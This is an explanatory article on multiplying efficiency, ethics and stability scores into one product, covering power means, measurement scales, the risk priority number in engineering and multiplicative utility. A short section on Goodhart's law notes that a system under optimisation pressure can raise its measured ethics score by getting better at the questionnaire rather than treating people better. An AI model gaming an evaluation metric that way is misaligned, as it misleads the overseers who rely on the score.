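# Multiplying Scores for Ethics, Efficiency and Stability: What the Product Means and How It Is Gamed

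## What it means to multiply scores for ethics, efficiency and stability

A composite score is a single number computed from several others. Governments, firms and researchers use composite scores to rank things that differ in more than one respect: countries by health, schooling and income, say, or computer programs by speed and accuracy. The usual recipe is a weighted average. A less common one is to multiply the separate scores, which then go by the name of factors, and the result is a product score. (The United Nations' Human Development Index, a geometric mean of three indicators, is the best-known relative.)

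Multiplying scores is particularly appealing when one of them measures ethics. Suppose a city wants to judge a care provider, or a laboratory wants to judge an AI agent, on efficiency (how much it gets done for the cost), ethics (how well it treats the people it deals with) and stability (how steadily it performs). Adding the three scores would let great efficiency make up for bad ethics. The product, efficiency × ethics × stability, is meant to prevent that. There seems to be no established index with exactly this form, so it serves below as a worked example, with each factor running from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

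### Why not just add?

A weighted sum multiplies each score by a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and adds the results: w₁x + w₂y + w₃z. With equal weights, this is the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean. *EEFA* (2026), a framework for evaluating the conduct of AI agents, calculates its overall ethics score this way. It scores agents from 0 to 10 on five dimensions, using evidence such as their messages and their use of software tools. One dimension carries 25% of the weight, so an agent that scores 0 on it and 10 on the other four gets 7.5 overall, which is higher than an agent that scores 7 on everything.

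Lonkar (2026) proved in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* that every weighted sum of two or more scores has this problem. The proof compares a system that is perfect except for a zero on the critical dimension with one that has the same middling score b on everything. If the critical dimension has weight w, the first system gets 1 − w and the second gets b, so the first wins whenever b is below 1 − w. Giving ethics more weight makes this happen for fewer values of b but doesn't prevent it. With 80% of the weight on ethics, an option that scores zero on ethics can still get 0.2, which beats an option that scores 0.15 on everything.

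This is called compensation, where a gain on one factor makes up for a loss on another. Whether it is a fault depends on the factors. Mazziotta and Pareto (2020), in *Composite Indices Construction*, give the example of hospital beds and hospital doctors. The two tend to rise together, but extra beds don't make up for a shortage of doctors. Following earlier work, they advise using a multiplicative formula when a reasonable level of every component is crucial to overall performance.

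The main case for a product is the argument from necessary inputs. If an outcome fails whenever any one input is missing, its score should be zero whenever any factor is zero, which is true of a product but not of a sum. The intuition also appears outside statistics. *life as multiplication*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, uses multiplication as a metaphor for ethics, in which deontology (the ethics of duties and prohibitions) prevents "catastrophic zeros".

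The argument only establishes that the score should be zero when an input is entirely absent, not what it should be when all the inputs are present to some degree. Other formulas also give zero whenever a factor is zero, including the smallest of the three factors and the square of the product. Beds and doctors fit the smallest-factor rule better than the product does. If a hospital has half the doctors it needs, doubling its beds will not restore its care, yet halving one factor and doubling another leaves the product unchanged.

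### Three options and a family of averages

Take three options, with the factors always in the order efficiency, ethics, stability:

- A = (0.6, 0.6, 0.6)
- B = (1.0, 0.05, 0.9)
- C = (0.9, 0.9, 0)

A is mediocre on all three measures. B is maximally efficient but treats people terribly. C is efficient and decent but has no stability. Their arithmetic means are 0.60, 0.65 and 0.60, so B ranks first by the mean, and A and C tie. Their products are 0.216, 0.045 and 0, so A ranks first by the product, well ahead of B, and C ranks last.

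Products of several fractions look alarmingly small, so people often report the geometric mean instead, which is the nth root of the product of n factors (here, the cube root). It is 0.6 again for A, about 0.356 for B and still 0 for C. Taking the root doesn't change which product is larger, so the geometric mean and the plain product rank options identically. To weight the scores unequally, one can use the weights as exponents, as in xᵃyᵇzᶜ.

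A product is also a sum in disguise. For positive factors,

log(xyz) = log x + log y + log z.

Ranking options by the product of their scores gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the scores' logarithms. In base 10, A's logarithms total about −0.67 and B's about −1.35, with ethics alone contributing −1.30 to B's total. Because logarithms turn ratios into differences, a factor's effect on the product depends on the proportion by which it changes. Raising ethics from 0.05 to 0.10 doubles the product, as does raising it from 0.5 to 1.0. The equivalence fails when a factor is zero, because zero has no logarithm. As a factor approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so no finite gain in the other factors can keep offsetting the drop.

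The arithmetic and geometric means both belong to a larger family, the power means. With an exponent p and weights that add up to 1, the power mean of three factors is

Mₚ = (w₁xᵖ + w₂yᵖ + w₃zᵖ)^(1/p).

At p = 1 the power mean is the arithmetic mean. At p = 0 the formula is undefined because it contains 1/p, so mathematicians use the limit as p approaches 0, which is the geometric mean. As p falls towards minus infinity, the power mean approaches the smallest factor. For any option, the power mean never rises as p falls, and it stays the same only if all the factors are equal, as they are in A.

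| Power mean, equal weights | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 2 (quadratic mean) | 0.600 | 0.777 | 0.735 |
| p = 1 (arithmetic mean) | 0.600 | 0.650 | 0.600 |
| p = 0 (geometric mean) | 0.600 | 0.356 | 0 |
| p = −1 (harmonic mean) | 0.600 | 0.136 | 0 |
| Limit at minus infinity (minimum) | 0.600 | 0.050 | 0 |

So p controls how much a high score on one criterion can compensate for a low score on another. Mazziotta and Pareto class the arithmetic mean as compensatory, the minimum as non-compensatory, and the geometric and harmonic means as partially compensatory, with only a low penalty for imbalance in the geometric case. The ranking of A and B reverses at a p of roughly 0.77, and every smaller value puts A above B, as the product does. Wanting A to rank above B is therefore not enough reason to choose the product over the other formulas in that range.

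The difference between adding and multiplying also depends on how far apart the factors are. Mazziotta and Pareto computed well-being scores for the twenty Italian regions from five indicators, each rescaled to an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The geometric mean was never more than 0.3 points below the arithmetic mean. Campania had the largest gap, with an arithmetic mean of 86.0 and a geometric mean of 85.7, although its lowest indicator was 75.6. Because the rescaled values were all fairly close to 100, multiplying them hardly penalised imbalance. A designer who switches from adding to multiplying to protect the weakest dimension may therefore get almost no protection from the switch alone.

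### Compensation everywhere except at zero

When scores are multiplied, a high score can compensate for a low one unless the low one is exactly zero. C has a zero, so its product stays at zero however high its other scores are. B is behind, but higher scores on its other measures would still raise its product.

Option D = (1.0, 0.22, 1.0) shows this. Its ethics factor is little more than a third of A's, yet D wins with a product of 0.22 against A's 0.216. Lonkar found that when scores are added, the overall ranking can be the reverse of the ranking on the critical dimension, and D shows that this can also happen when they are multiplied. Multiplication does rule out the extreme case, in which the winner has a zero.

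The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a manual for people who build national indices, states that under both linear and geometric aggregation, a high score on one dimension can offset a low score on another. In a weighted sum, the rate of this trade-off is constant, while under a geometric formula a country with a low score on one indicator needs much higher scores on the others to make up for it. The handbook therefore considers neither formula suitable if the analyst has decided that economic gains cannot compensate for a loss of social cohesion or damage to the environment. The same objection applies to efficiency × ethics × stability if the designer means that efficiency and stability cannot compensate for poor ethics. People who propose products often confuse this requirement with a weaker one, that compensation should take much higher scores elsewhere, and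 a product meets only the weaker requirement.

If no factor can exceed 1, multiplication gives some protection against low scores even when they are above zero. The product is never larger than its smallest factor, so anything that beats A must score above 0.216 on every factor, including ethics. Equal-weight addition sets no such minimum, since (1, 0, 1) averages 0.67 and beats A. But nobody chose the minimum of 0.216, which is the product of A's scores. Against a rival with 0.6 on each of five factors instead of three, it drops to about 0.08. If a factor has no ceiling, the minimum disappears. For example, if efficiency meant tasks per hour relative to a benchmark, it could exceed 1, and B would overtake A once its efficiency passed 4.8, with its ethics still at 0.05.

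The exemption for zeros is also narrow in practice, because a marking scheme may seldom produce a zero. In *EEFA*, each dimension has four or five sub-criteria, marked 0, 1 or 2, and scores zero only if all of them do. A single "partial" mark among five raises the dimension to 1 out of 10. Under a similar scheme, one such mark for stability would change C to (0.9, 0.9, 0.1), with a product of 0.081, moving it from last place to above B.

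### Products already in use

The published scores most similar to the worked example come from driving. *DriveHierarchy* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that control a simulated car, scores each scene as route completion × safety × efficiency. It multiplies them so that progress along the route alone cannot hide unsafe or inefficient driving, which is the same reason as in the ethics case.

Bench2Drive, another simulated benchmark, uses a similar score with published penalties, which show how progress along a route can compensate for infractions. *SafeDrive* (2026) gives the score for a route as the percentage completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, and 0.70 for running a red light. A car that completes the whole route but hits one pedestrian scores 50, more than the 45 given to a car that commits no infractions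 but completes only 45% of the route. Because no penalty factor is zero, no single infraction reduces a route's score to zero. The benchmark then averages the scores over all routes, so good drives can also offset bad ones. It separately counts successful routes, a stricter measure that excludes any route with an infraction.

Some measures of AI trustworthiness also use multiplication. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov, 2026) describes a composite of accuracy, explainability (roughly, how far a model's predictions depend on declared features) and robustness to disturbed inputs. The composite can be an arithmetic, geometric or quadratic mean. In the table above, B beats A under the arithmetic mean, beats it by more under the quadratic mean, and falls far behind it under the geometric mean, because the quadratic mean rewards a lopsided system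 and the geometric mean penalises it. None of these scores measures ethical or caring conduct as such, but they show that people do multiply conduct-like scores, and for the reason given here.

Lonkar also considers a geometric score for software that reads financial documents. He notes that it penalises a very low score on any dimension more strongly than a sum does, but "still does not encode absolute safety requirements". He would use either the geometric score or the sum as a secondary summary, to rank systems that have already met separate limits on critical errors.

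### When the score becomes a target

In practice, somebody has to measure each factor. An ethics score of 0.6 is the output of a questionnaire, an audit or a classifier, rather than ethical conduct itself. When such a measurement is rewarded in place of the real goal, it is called a proxy. Optimisation pressure is how hard someone searches, selects or trains for a high score. A researcher who scores three options once applies very little. A company that pays its managers by the score applies more, and a training process that adjusts a program over millions of trials to raise the score may apply a great deal.

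Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, trace it to the economist Charles Goodhart, who proposed it in 1975 after central banks adopted monetary measures as targets and the link between those measures and inflation broke down. Strathern's popular 1997 wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Thomas and Uminsky give the example of a target for emergency waiting times in English hospitals in the 2000s. Some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to free up staff for the emergency room, and others kept patients waiting in queues of ambulances. Official figures showed 90% of patients being seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey reported this.

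Thomas and Uminsky recommend using a slate of several measures, partly because it is harder to game many at once, and they advise against reducing the slate to a single score. A product score uses several measures but combines them into one number, which gives people a single target to game. The formula also affects which measure they try to raise. The OECD expects geometric aggregation to give countries more reason to work on their weakest dimensions, since gains there improve their position most. B's weakest dimension is ethics, and raising its measured ethics from 0.05 to 0.10 doubles its whole score, whether B treats people better or only gets better at answering the questionnaire.

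## When a product of scores has a meaning

Saying that B's ethics doubled from 0.05 to 0.10 assumes that one amount of ethics can be twice another. Such ratios are meaningful for lengths and weights, but they may not be for questionnaire ratings. If they aren't, the product can depend on the arbitrary numbers assigned to the answers.

### Scales and what one may do to them

Measurement theory sorts scales by how much of their numbering is arbitrary. Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *Meaningful, useful and legitimate information in the use of index numbers*, follow the classification that the psychologist S. S. Stevens published in 1946. On a ratio scale, such as length or mass, the only permitted change is to multiply every value by the same positive constant, which changes the unit but leaves zero fixed. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, one may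 also add a constant, because the zero point is arbitrary too. On an ordinal scale, such as the ranking of minerals by hardness, only the order has meaning, so any renumbering that keeps the order is permitted.

In the technical sense, a statement is meaningful if no permitted change of scale alters whether it is true. In Fahrenheit, 80 degrees is twice 40, but in Celsius the same temperatures are 26.67 and 4.44, and the first is six times the second. So "twice as hot" is meaningless here. A meaningful statement can still be false. Roberts and colleagues give the example "I weigh 1,000 times what I did a year ago", which is meaningful because it is false in every unit. They also report an objection that the term encourages people to disregard "meaningless" statements that might still be informative.

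The statement to test for a composite score is "X scores higher than Y". Suppose efficiency is the number of tasks completed per hour, which has a true zero, and inspectors rate ethics on five levels. Option X completes 9 tasks per hour and gets the second-lowest ethics rating. Option Y completes 5 and gets the middle rating. The table shows their products under four ways of numbering the five levels.

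| Numbers for the five ethics levels | X | Y | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 9 × 2 = 18 | 5 × 3 = 15 | X |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 9 × 1 = 9 | 5 × 2 = 10 | Y |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 9 × 2 = 18 | 5 × 4 = 20 | Y |
| −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | 9 × (−1) = −9 | 5 × 0 = 0 | Y |

The inspectors' judgements are the same in every row, but relabelling the ethics levels changes the ratios between their numbers, and the ranking by product depends on those ratios. X is 1.8 times as efficient as Y, so Y wins when its ethics number is more than 1.8 times X's. With the labels 1 to 5, Y's number is 1.5 times X's, so X wins. With 0 to 4 it is twice X's, so Y wins.

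Moving the zero can change a ranking by product but not a ranking by sum, because it takes the same amount off both sums. Adding efficiency and ethics gives X 11 and Y 8 in the first row, and 10 and 7 in the second. But other renumberings that keep the levels in order can change which sum is higher. If the five levels were 1, 2, 7, 8 and 9, X would get 11 and Y would get 12. So neither formula gives a reliable ranking when the ratings are purely ordinal.

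Negative scores cause a further problem, because two of them multiply to a positive. If ethics and stability are both scored from −1 to 1, an option with efficiency 0.9, ethics −0.5 and stability −0.5 gets 0.225, which beats the 0.216 that option A gets for scoring 0.6 on everything. The scale has some appeal if only ethics can be negative, since an organisation that harms people efficiently would then score worse than one that harms them inefficiently.

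A common way to make indicators comparable is to subtract the average from each value and divide by the standard deviation. Welsch, in *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*, notes that this produces both positive and negative scores even when all the raw data are positive. Analysts can avoid negatives by adding a constant, as Mazziotta and Pareto did for the Italian regions. Their scale sets the average at 100 and puts zero ten standard deviations below it, a point with no special meaning in the data. Setting the average at 50 instead would have roughly doubled the penalty for imbalance.

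### The result of Ebert and Welsch

Changing the units of one score can reverse a comparison based on the arithmetic mean, but not one based on the product. Welsch gives an example from the Netherlands, where sulphur dioxide fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare between 1980 and 1985 while phosphorus rose from 306 to 310 kilotons. The arithmetic mean falls from 258 to 255, so overall pollution seems to have decreased. But phosphorus can also be expressed as the amount of nitrogen that would do the same damage, which is ten times as much. The phosphorus figures then become 3,060 and 3,100, the mean rises from 1,635 to 1,650, and pollution seems to have increased. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the product, falls in both cases, from 253.5 to 249.0 with the original figures and from 801.6 to 787.4 with the converted ones.

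Ebert and Welsch (2004), in *Meaningful environmental indices*, asked in general which indices give rankings that survive such changes. Welsch's later survey restates their answer. Suppose that:

- every variable is positive and on a ratio scale;
- anyone may change the unit of one variable without changing the others;
- the ranking is continuous, meaning that tiny changes in the variables never make it jump;
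- raising any one variable, with the others fixed, always raises the index.

Then the index has to rank options as a geometric mean does, possibly with unequal weights as exponents.

The reason can be sketched with two factors. Suppose that, for some option, doubling efficiency exactly makes up for halving ethics. Changing the units of the two factors can give that option any pair of positive scores without changing the ranking, so the same exchange must balance from every starting point. Making it twice shows that quadrupling efficiency makes up for quartering ethics. Multiplying efficiency by √2 must also make up for dividing ethics by √2, since if that raised or lowered the index, doing it twice would too, and doing it twice is the original exchange. By continuity, multiplying efficiency by any positive number makes up for dividing ethics by the same number. So the index is constant wherever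 efficiency × ethics is constant, and it ranks options by the plain product.

The theorem fixes the form of the index but not its exponents. The equal exponents came from assuming that doubling one score makes up for halving another, which is a value judgement. If doubling efficiency made up only for a 20% cut in ethics, the same steps would give ethics an exponent about 3.1 times that of efficiency.

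One convenience of exponents is that, unlike weights in a sum, they don't depend on units. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, imagine a sustainability index in which an extra €100 million of GDP can offset a fall of one point in the percentage of protected species. Protected species then need 100 million times the weight of GDP if GDP is measured in euros, but only 100 times the weight if it is measured in millions of euros. Munda and Nardo conclude that the standard practice of setting such weights by how important each variable seems is a mistake, because a weight in a sum is always a trade-off rate.

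If each variable is instead on its own interval scale, the only meaningful continuous indices are "dictatorial", meaning they follow one variable and ignore the rest. If every variable has to count, no continuous index is meaningful. The same holds when one variable is on an interval scale and the other is on a ratio scale. Welsch gives the example of water quality indices, which he says cannot meaningfully combine temperature with pollutant loads. An index that multiplies tasks per hour by an interval-scale ethics rating has the same defect.

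The product is for variables that nobody knows how to convert into one another. When more is known about how the variables relate, other formulas can be used. If the variables all share a unit that can only be changed for all of them at once, any power mean is meaningful, including the arithmetic mean. If there is a scientific conversion rate, a sum is the natural choice. For example, nitrogen and phosphorus both over-fertilise water, so an index of that damage can convert one into the other at the ten-to-one rate and add them.

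### Does an ethics rating qualify?

Scores for ethics, efficiency and stability usually have no true zero. A questionnaire with answers from "never" to "always" gives only an order, as do marks of 0, 1 and 2 like those in the *EEFA* framework. Adding up several such marks doesn't create a true zero. A total of zero means that the agent met none of the listed criteria even in part, and a different list would have put the zero somewhere else.

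Rescaling the data doesn't help either. A common method subtracts the lowest observed value and divides by the range, so that the worst provider in the sample gets 0 and the best gets 1. Welsch points out that the lowest and highest values can change as new observations arrive. When the lowest value moves, so does the zero, which means that adding one terrible provider to the sample could reorder the others in a product. (In bargaining theory, the outcome if talks fail can serve as a natural zero, but an ethics questionnaire has nothing like it.)

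Counts do better because they have a real zero, whether they give the share of patients whose consent a clinic obtained or the share whose consent it failed to obtain. But the two shares can produce opposite rankings. Say clinic P has an efficiency of 0.5 and obtains consent from 99% of patients, while clinic Q has an efficiency of 0.6 and obtains it from 97%. Multiplying efficiency by the share with consent gives P 0.495 and Q 0.582, so Q wins. Dividing efficiency by the share without consent gives P 50 and Q 20, so P wins. Dividing by a score is the same as multiplying by its reciprocal, so both indices have the approved form, and both keep their rankings under any change of units. At a given efficiency, a rise from 1% to 3% in the share of patients treated without consent lowers the first index by about 2% and the second by two thirds, and measurement theory provides no basis for choosing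 between them.

Welsch acknowledges that even with suitable data, a geometric mean may allow more compensation between scores than the designer finds acceptable. The theorem also covers only positive values, so it doesn't directly support the main attraction of products, which is that a single zero makes the whole product zero. Replacing zeros with a small positive number would satisfy the theorem, but someone would have to choose that number.

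### The risk priority number

Engineers have multiplied ratings for decades, and their experience is the best evidence on what goes wrong. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a procedure for listing the ways a product or process could fail and deciding which to fix first. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, traces it to 1949 and a United States military standard, and says Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s. A team gives each possible failure three ratings from 1 to 10: severity, occurrence (how often the cause arises) and detection (how hard the problem is to catch in time). The product of the three is the risk priority number (RPN), which runs from 1 to 1,000.

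A high score is bad here, so the danger is the reverse of the one with ethics, and a severe hazard can score low because its other two ratings are low. A failure with severity 10, which could endanger someone's life, has an RPN of only 80 if its occurrence is 4 and its detection 2. A failure with severity 3, a minor annoyance, gets 189 if its occurrence is 7 and its detection 9. A team that starts with the highest RPN would deal with the annoyance first.

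Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, found that the three ratings can combine in 1,000 ways but give only 120 different products. Although the maximum RPN is 1,000, 862 of the combinations score below 360. Fifteen combinations score exactly 360. Under the car industry's rating criteria, one of these is a hazard that strikes without warning in about one vehicle in three, and that engineers have a moderately high chance of catching at the design stage. Another is a flaw in fit and finish that is about as common, but that they can't catch at that stage. Wheeler calls any RPN "nonsense squared", arguing that multiplication needs ratio scales and the ratings are ordinal.

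Bowles had already made a similar case in *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005). He objected to using ordinal numbers as quantities, and also to the gaps between possible values, to identical RPNs for failures with extremely different characteristics, and to uneven sensitivity to small changes. The uneven sensitivity results from multiplying. Raising occurrence from 1 to 2 adds 100 points if severity and detection are both 10, but only one point if both are 1.

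Occurrence ratings can be far from proportional to the probabilities they represent. *dP-FMEA* (Maisano, Franceschini and Antonelli, 2020) reproduces a table of rating criteria in which a 10 stands for a failure probability of about 10%, an 8 for 2%, a 5 for 0.05% and a 4 for 0.01%. Going from 4 to 8, or from 5 to 10, doubles the rating and therefore the RPN, but the failure becomes 200 times as likely. The ratings behave roughly like logarithms of the probability, so adding them would arguably have been closer to what the inventors of the RPN wanted, at least for occurrence.

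The usual defence of the RPN is that nobody should take it so literally. One engineer who commented on Wheeler's article called the RPN an aid to judgement rather than a substitute for it, and said that a failure with a very high severity rating needs attention whatever its RPN. *Inconvenient Truth*, a post by the consultancy QbDWorks on risk assessment in drug development, argues that people can agree on which of two extreme cases is riskier, though they may quibble over intermediate ones.

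If one failure is at least as bad as another on all three ratings and worse on one, its RPN is higher. This holds whatever positive numbers are assigned to the levels, as long as their order is kept. But the sum of the ratings would also rank those two failures correctly. The choice of formula matters only when each failure is worse than the other on some rating, and the RPN is unreliable in those cases. Some practitioners limit the damage by using the RPN only to break ties. Accendo Reliability, for example, has teams sort by severity first, so a failure with severity 10 and an RPN of 40 comes right after the top failure on the list, which has severity 10 and an RPN of 200.

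The industry's standards bodies gradually moved away from the RPN. In a manual for machinery, AIAG (2012), the American car industry's standards group, suggested that the RPN should not be the primary means of assessing risk, and advised against acting only when it exceeds a threshold. In 2019, AIAG and its German counterpart, the VDA, published a joint handbook that replaced the RPN with tables of "action priority" (AIAG, 2019). VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) lists the replacement among the most important changes. The team looks up its three ratings in a table, which gives a priority of high, medium or low. Severity has the most influence, then occurrence, then detection. In the example above, the life-threatening failure gets a high priority and the annoyance a low one. However, Barsalou notes that a 2021 standard from SAE, the engineers' association, still allows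 either method.

To compare the two methods, Barsalou generated 10,000 random combinations of ratings. The table gave 3,199 of them a high priority, but 249 of those (7.8%) had an RPN below 100. Some customers or textbooks might use 100 as the threshold for action, in which case those 249 failures would have gone unaddressed. Another 625 combinations had a low priority but an RPN of 100 or more. Because the ratings were random, these figures don't measure how often companies overlook hazards in real products.

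Replacing the product with a table fixed the product's worst error, which was making an easily detected hazard look harmless, but the table ignores some real improvements. Quality Digest (2020) describes a case in which workers have to seat a part correctly before a drill makes holes in it. The ratings are 7, 8 and 8, and the priority is high. The factory then adds an electrical sensor for about $25, which stops the drill from running unless the part is in place, and the errors disappear. Detection improves from 8 to 2, but the priority stays high because detection has so little influence in the table. The RPN would have dropped from 448 to 112.

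### Multiplying probabilities

Another engineer who commented on Wheeler's article proposed keeping the multiplication but replacing severity with the cost of the failure in dollars, occurrence with the probability that it happens, and detection with the probability that nobody catches it. The product is then the expected cost of the failure, which has a unit and a true zero. He added that measuring the three inputs exactly is "far easier in theory than in practice".

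Multiplying scores is most clearly right when the scores are probabilities. Suppose a care visit counts as a success only if the carer finishes the work, treats the patient properly and arrives on schedule. If these happen in 90%, 80% and 95% of visits, and are independent of each other, all three happen in 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 68.4% of visits. The product is the share of visits that succeed, which an inspector could check by counting.

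Independence is a strong assumption, though. If option A's three scores of 0.6 are probabilities, multiplying them gives a 21.6% chance that everything goes right. But the true figure could be as high as 60%, if the same visits succeed in all three respects, or as low as zero, if every visit fails in at least one. The product is the same in each case. If inspectors check the same visits for all three, they don't need the product, since they can count the visits in which everything went right. It is useful when the evidence for each factor comes from a different source.

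The calculation also treats every failure alike, so a visit in which the carer arrives late counts as much as one in which the carer hits the patient. This makes sense for a rocket launch, because any failed part loses the rocket. Using it for efficiency × ethics × stability means no longer treating ethics as special, and reducing each factor to pass or fail.

### Keeney and Raiffa's multiplicative utility

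The other well-founded case comes from decision theory. Keeney and Raiffa, in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), start from a person's choices between gambles and ask what formula could represent them. A utility is a number assigned to each outcome so that the person prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility. Let uᵢ be the utility of factor i taken alone, running from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best. Under the conditions below, the overall utility u satisfies

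1 + Ku = (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₂u₂)(1 + Kk₃u₃).

Each constant kᵢ is the overall utility when factor i is at its best and the others are at their worst. To find k₁ for efficiency, one might ask the person to compare two offers. The first guarantees perfect efficiency with the worst ethics and stability. The second gives the best of all three with probability p and the worst of all three otherwise. The value of p at which the person has no preference is k₁. The constant K then follows from the others, because setting every utility to 1 gives 1 + K = (1 + Kk₁)(1 + Kk₂)(1 + Kk₃).

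If the three kᵢ add up to 1, K is zero and the formula becomes a weighted sum. If they add up to less than 1, K is positive and good scores reinforce each other, as in a product. If they add up to more than 1, K is negative and one good score partly replaces another. The person's answers therefore determine whether to add or multiply.

Here are the three options from the previous section, treating their scores as the utilities uᵢ.

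| | A (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | B (1.0, 0.05, 0.9) | C (0.9, 0.9, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each kᵢ = 0.3 (K ≈ 0.36) | 0.576 | 0.617 | 0.566 |
| Each kᵢ = 0.1 (K ≈ 15.4) | 0.398 | 0.359 | 0.305 |
| Plain product | 0.216 | 0.045 | 0 |

The efficient abuser B ranks first with kᵢ at 0.3, even though the formula is multiplicative, while A ranks first with kᵢ at 0.1. C never drops to zero in the first two rows, because each bracket equals 1 when its factor is at its worst. The plain product is the limit as all the kᵢ shrink to zero, so it represents someone for whom perfect efficiency and perfect ethics together are worth nothing if stability is at its worst. A few people may think this about a few kinds of factor, but anyone who proposes a plain product is, knowingly or not, claiming it.

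Ebert and Welsch's negative result doesn't rule out the formula, even though utilities of this kind have an arbitrary zero and unit. The formula's constants come from the person's choices and change whenever the zero or unit changes. They relate the scales to each other, much as a conversion rate relates nitrogen to phosphorus.

The formula requires mutual utility independence, which means that choices between gambles on any of the factors don't depend on the fixed levels of the others. For example, someone who prefers a guaranteed middling efficiency to a coin toss between the best and the worst must prefer it whether ethics is excellent or dreadful. This condition is doubtful for ethics. Efficiency is welcome in a decent care provider, but an efficient abuser reaches more victims, and a person who sees this would want efficiency to be low when ethics is bad. The plain product can't express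 that preference either, because more efficiency always raises the product unless another factor is exactly zero.

### Counting the same thing twice

Both justifications also need factors that measure different things. If two factors partly measure the same thing, multiplying counts it twice. Suppose a city bases its ethics score e on patients' complaints, and those complaints also lower its stability score. Stability is then e × s, where s is everything else that makes a service steady. The product of efficiency x, ethics and stability is x × e × (e × s) = xe²s, so halving e cuts the score to a quarter. Ethics counts double, which someone might want, but nobody chose that weighting here.

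The RPN had this problem because one design change could improve two of its ratings. In the table that Maisano and colleagues reproduce, the best detection rating, 1, is for a process whose design makes defective parts impossible. Such a design also brings the probability of failure to about zero, which earns the best occurrence rating. If a factory had ratings of 7 for severity and 8 for both occurrence and detection, an error-proof fixture could take its RPN from 448 to 7. If the fixture counted only toward occurrence, the RPN would be 56.

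Two scores can be correlated without double counting. Hospital beds and doctors, for example, tend to rise together, but patients need both. A better check for double counting is whether one event, such as a single complaint, changes two scores. If it does, the simplest fix is to count it in only one of them. If two factors are the same measurement under different names, giving each an exponent of ½ makes that measurement count once.

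If the scores are probabilities and each is measured only among the visits that passed the earlier ones, their product equals the share of visits that went well, even if the scores are not independent. Suppose 10% of visits involve abuse, each of these counts as a failure of both ethics and stability, and nothing else goes wrong. Ethics and stability each score 0.9 and their product is 0.81, although 90% of visits went well. If inspectors measure stability only among the visits without abuse, the stability score is 1 and the product is the correct 0.9.

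## How a near-zero factor takes over the score

Even when every factor has a true zero and nothing counts twice, the smallest factor in a product has the most influence. As it approaches zero, changes in the others hardly affect the score. The best-documented case is the Human Development Index, which changed from an arithmetic to a geometric mean in 2010. Critics found that the new formula put a very low value on longer lives in the poorest countries.

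### What one more point is worth

The marginal value of a factor is how fast the composite score rises as that factor rises. In the product P = xyz, raising x by a small amount raises P by yz times that amount, so the marginal value of x is yz, or P/x. In general, the marginal value of factor xᵢ is the product of all the other factors, P/xᵢ.

| Marginal value of | A (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | B (1.0, 0.05, 0.9) |
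|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 0.36 | 0.045 |
| Ethics | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| Stability | 0.36 | 0.05 |

The trade-off rate is how much of one factor it takes to offset a small loss of another, and it equals the ratio of their marginal values. For ethics (y) against efficiency (x), the rate is (P/y) ÷ (P/x) = x/y. At A this is one to one. At B it is 1.0/0.05 = 20, so offsetting a small loss of ethics takes 20 times as much efficiency. With a weighted sum, the rate would be the same at A and B.

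A point is 0.01, and the rate is exact only for tiny changes. If B's ethics fell from 0.05 to 0.04, its efficiency would have to rise by 25 points to keep the product the same, but its efficiency is already at the maximum.

Taking the geometric mean instead of the plain product changes all three marginal values by the same proportion, so the trade-off rates don't change. Exponents do change the rates, but much less than the factors do. Doubling the exponent on ethics doubles the rate, while going from A to B multiplies it by 20. Other power means are milder or harsher. With p = ½, one point of ethics at B is worth about 4.5 points of efficiency, and with the harmonic mean it is worth 400.

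The formula protects whichever factor is smallest, which may not be ethics. Suppose option E = (0.05, 0.9, 0.9) is a provider that is kind and steady but extremely slow. Its product is 0.0405, and one point of efficiency is worth 18 points of ethics. If E doubles its efficiency to 0.10 by rushing its patients, its ethics can fall from 0.9 to 0.46 and its score will rise to 0.0414. Multiplication therefore makes trading ethics for efficiency very attractive to slow providers, even if the designer chose it to prevent that trade.

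### Which factor decides the ranking

The logarithm of a product is the sum of its factors' logarithms, so one factor decides which of two options scores higher whenever its logarithm differs between them by more than the other factors' logarithms do combined. A factor's range in ordinary units is a poor guide to whether this will happen.

Suppose a city compares nine providers with equal stability, one for each combination of efficiency (0.1, 0.2 or 0.4) and ethics (0.6, 0.75 or 0.9). Both factors have a range of 0.3, so they would have about the same influence in an unweighted sum. In the product, each step up in efficiency doubles the score, while going from the worst ethics to the best multiplies it by only 1.5. A more efficient provider therefore always scores higher, and ethics only affects the ranking of equally efficient providers. For example, a provider with efficiency 0.4 and ethics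 0.6 gets 0.24 before multiplying by stability, while one with efficiency 0.2 and ethics 0.9 gets 0.18.

In most groups the dominance is less complete. Suppose the logarithms of the three factors are independent and follow bell curves, and the logarithm of ethics has three times the standard deviation of each of the others. The product and ethics alone would then rank the same option first in 86% of pairs. Efficiency alone would agree with the product in 60% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. If all three logarithms had the same standard deviation, each factor would agree with the product in 70% of pairs.

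A factor's influence on the ranking depends on how widely its logarithm varies among the providers being ranked, so the same formula can rank mostly by ethics in one city and mostly by efficiency in another. Raising a factor to an exponent multiplies that spread by the exponent. A designer who wants the factors to have equal influence would have to look at the data before setting the exponents, and might have to change them when new providers joined.

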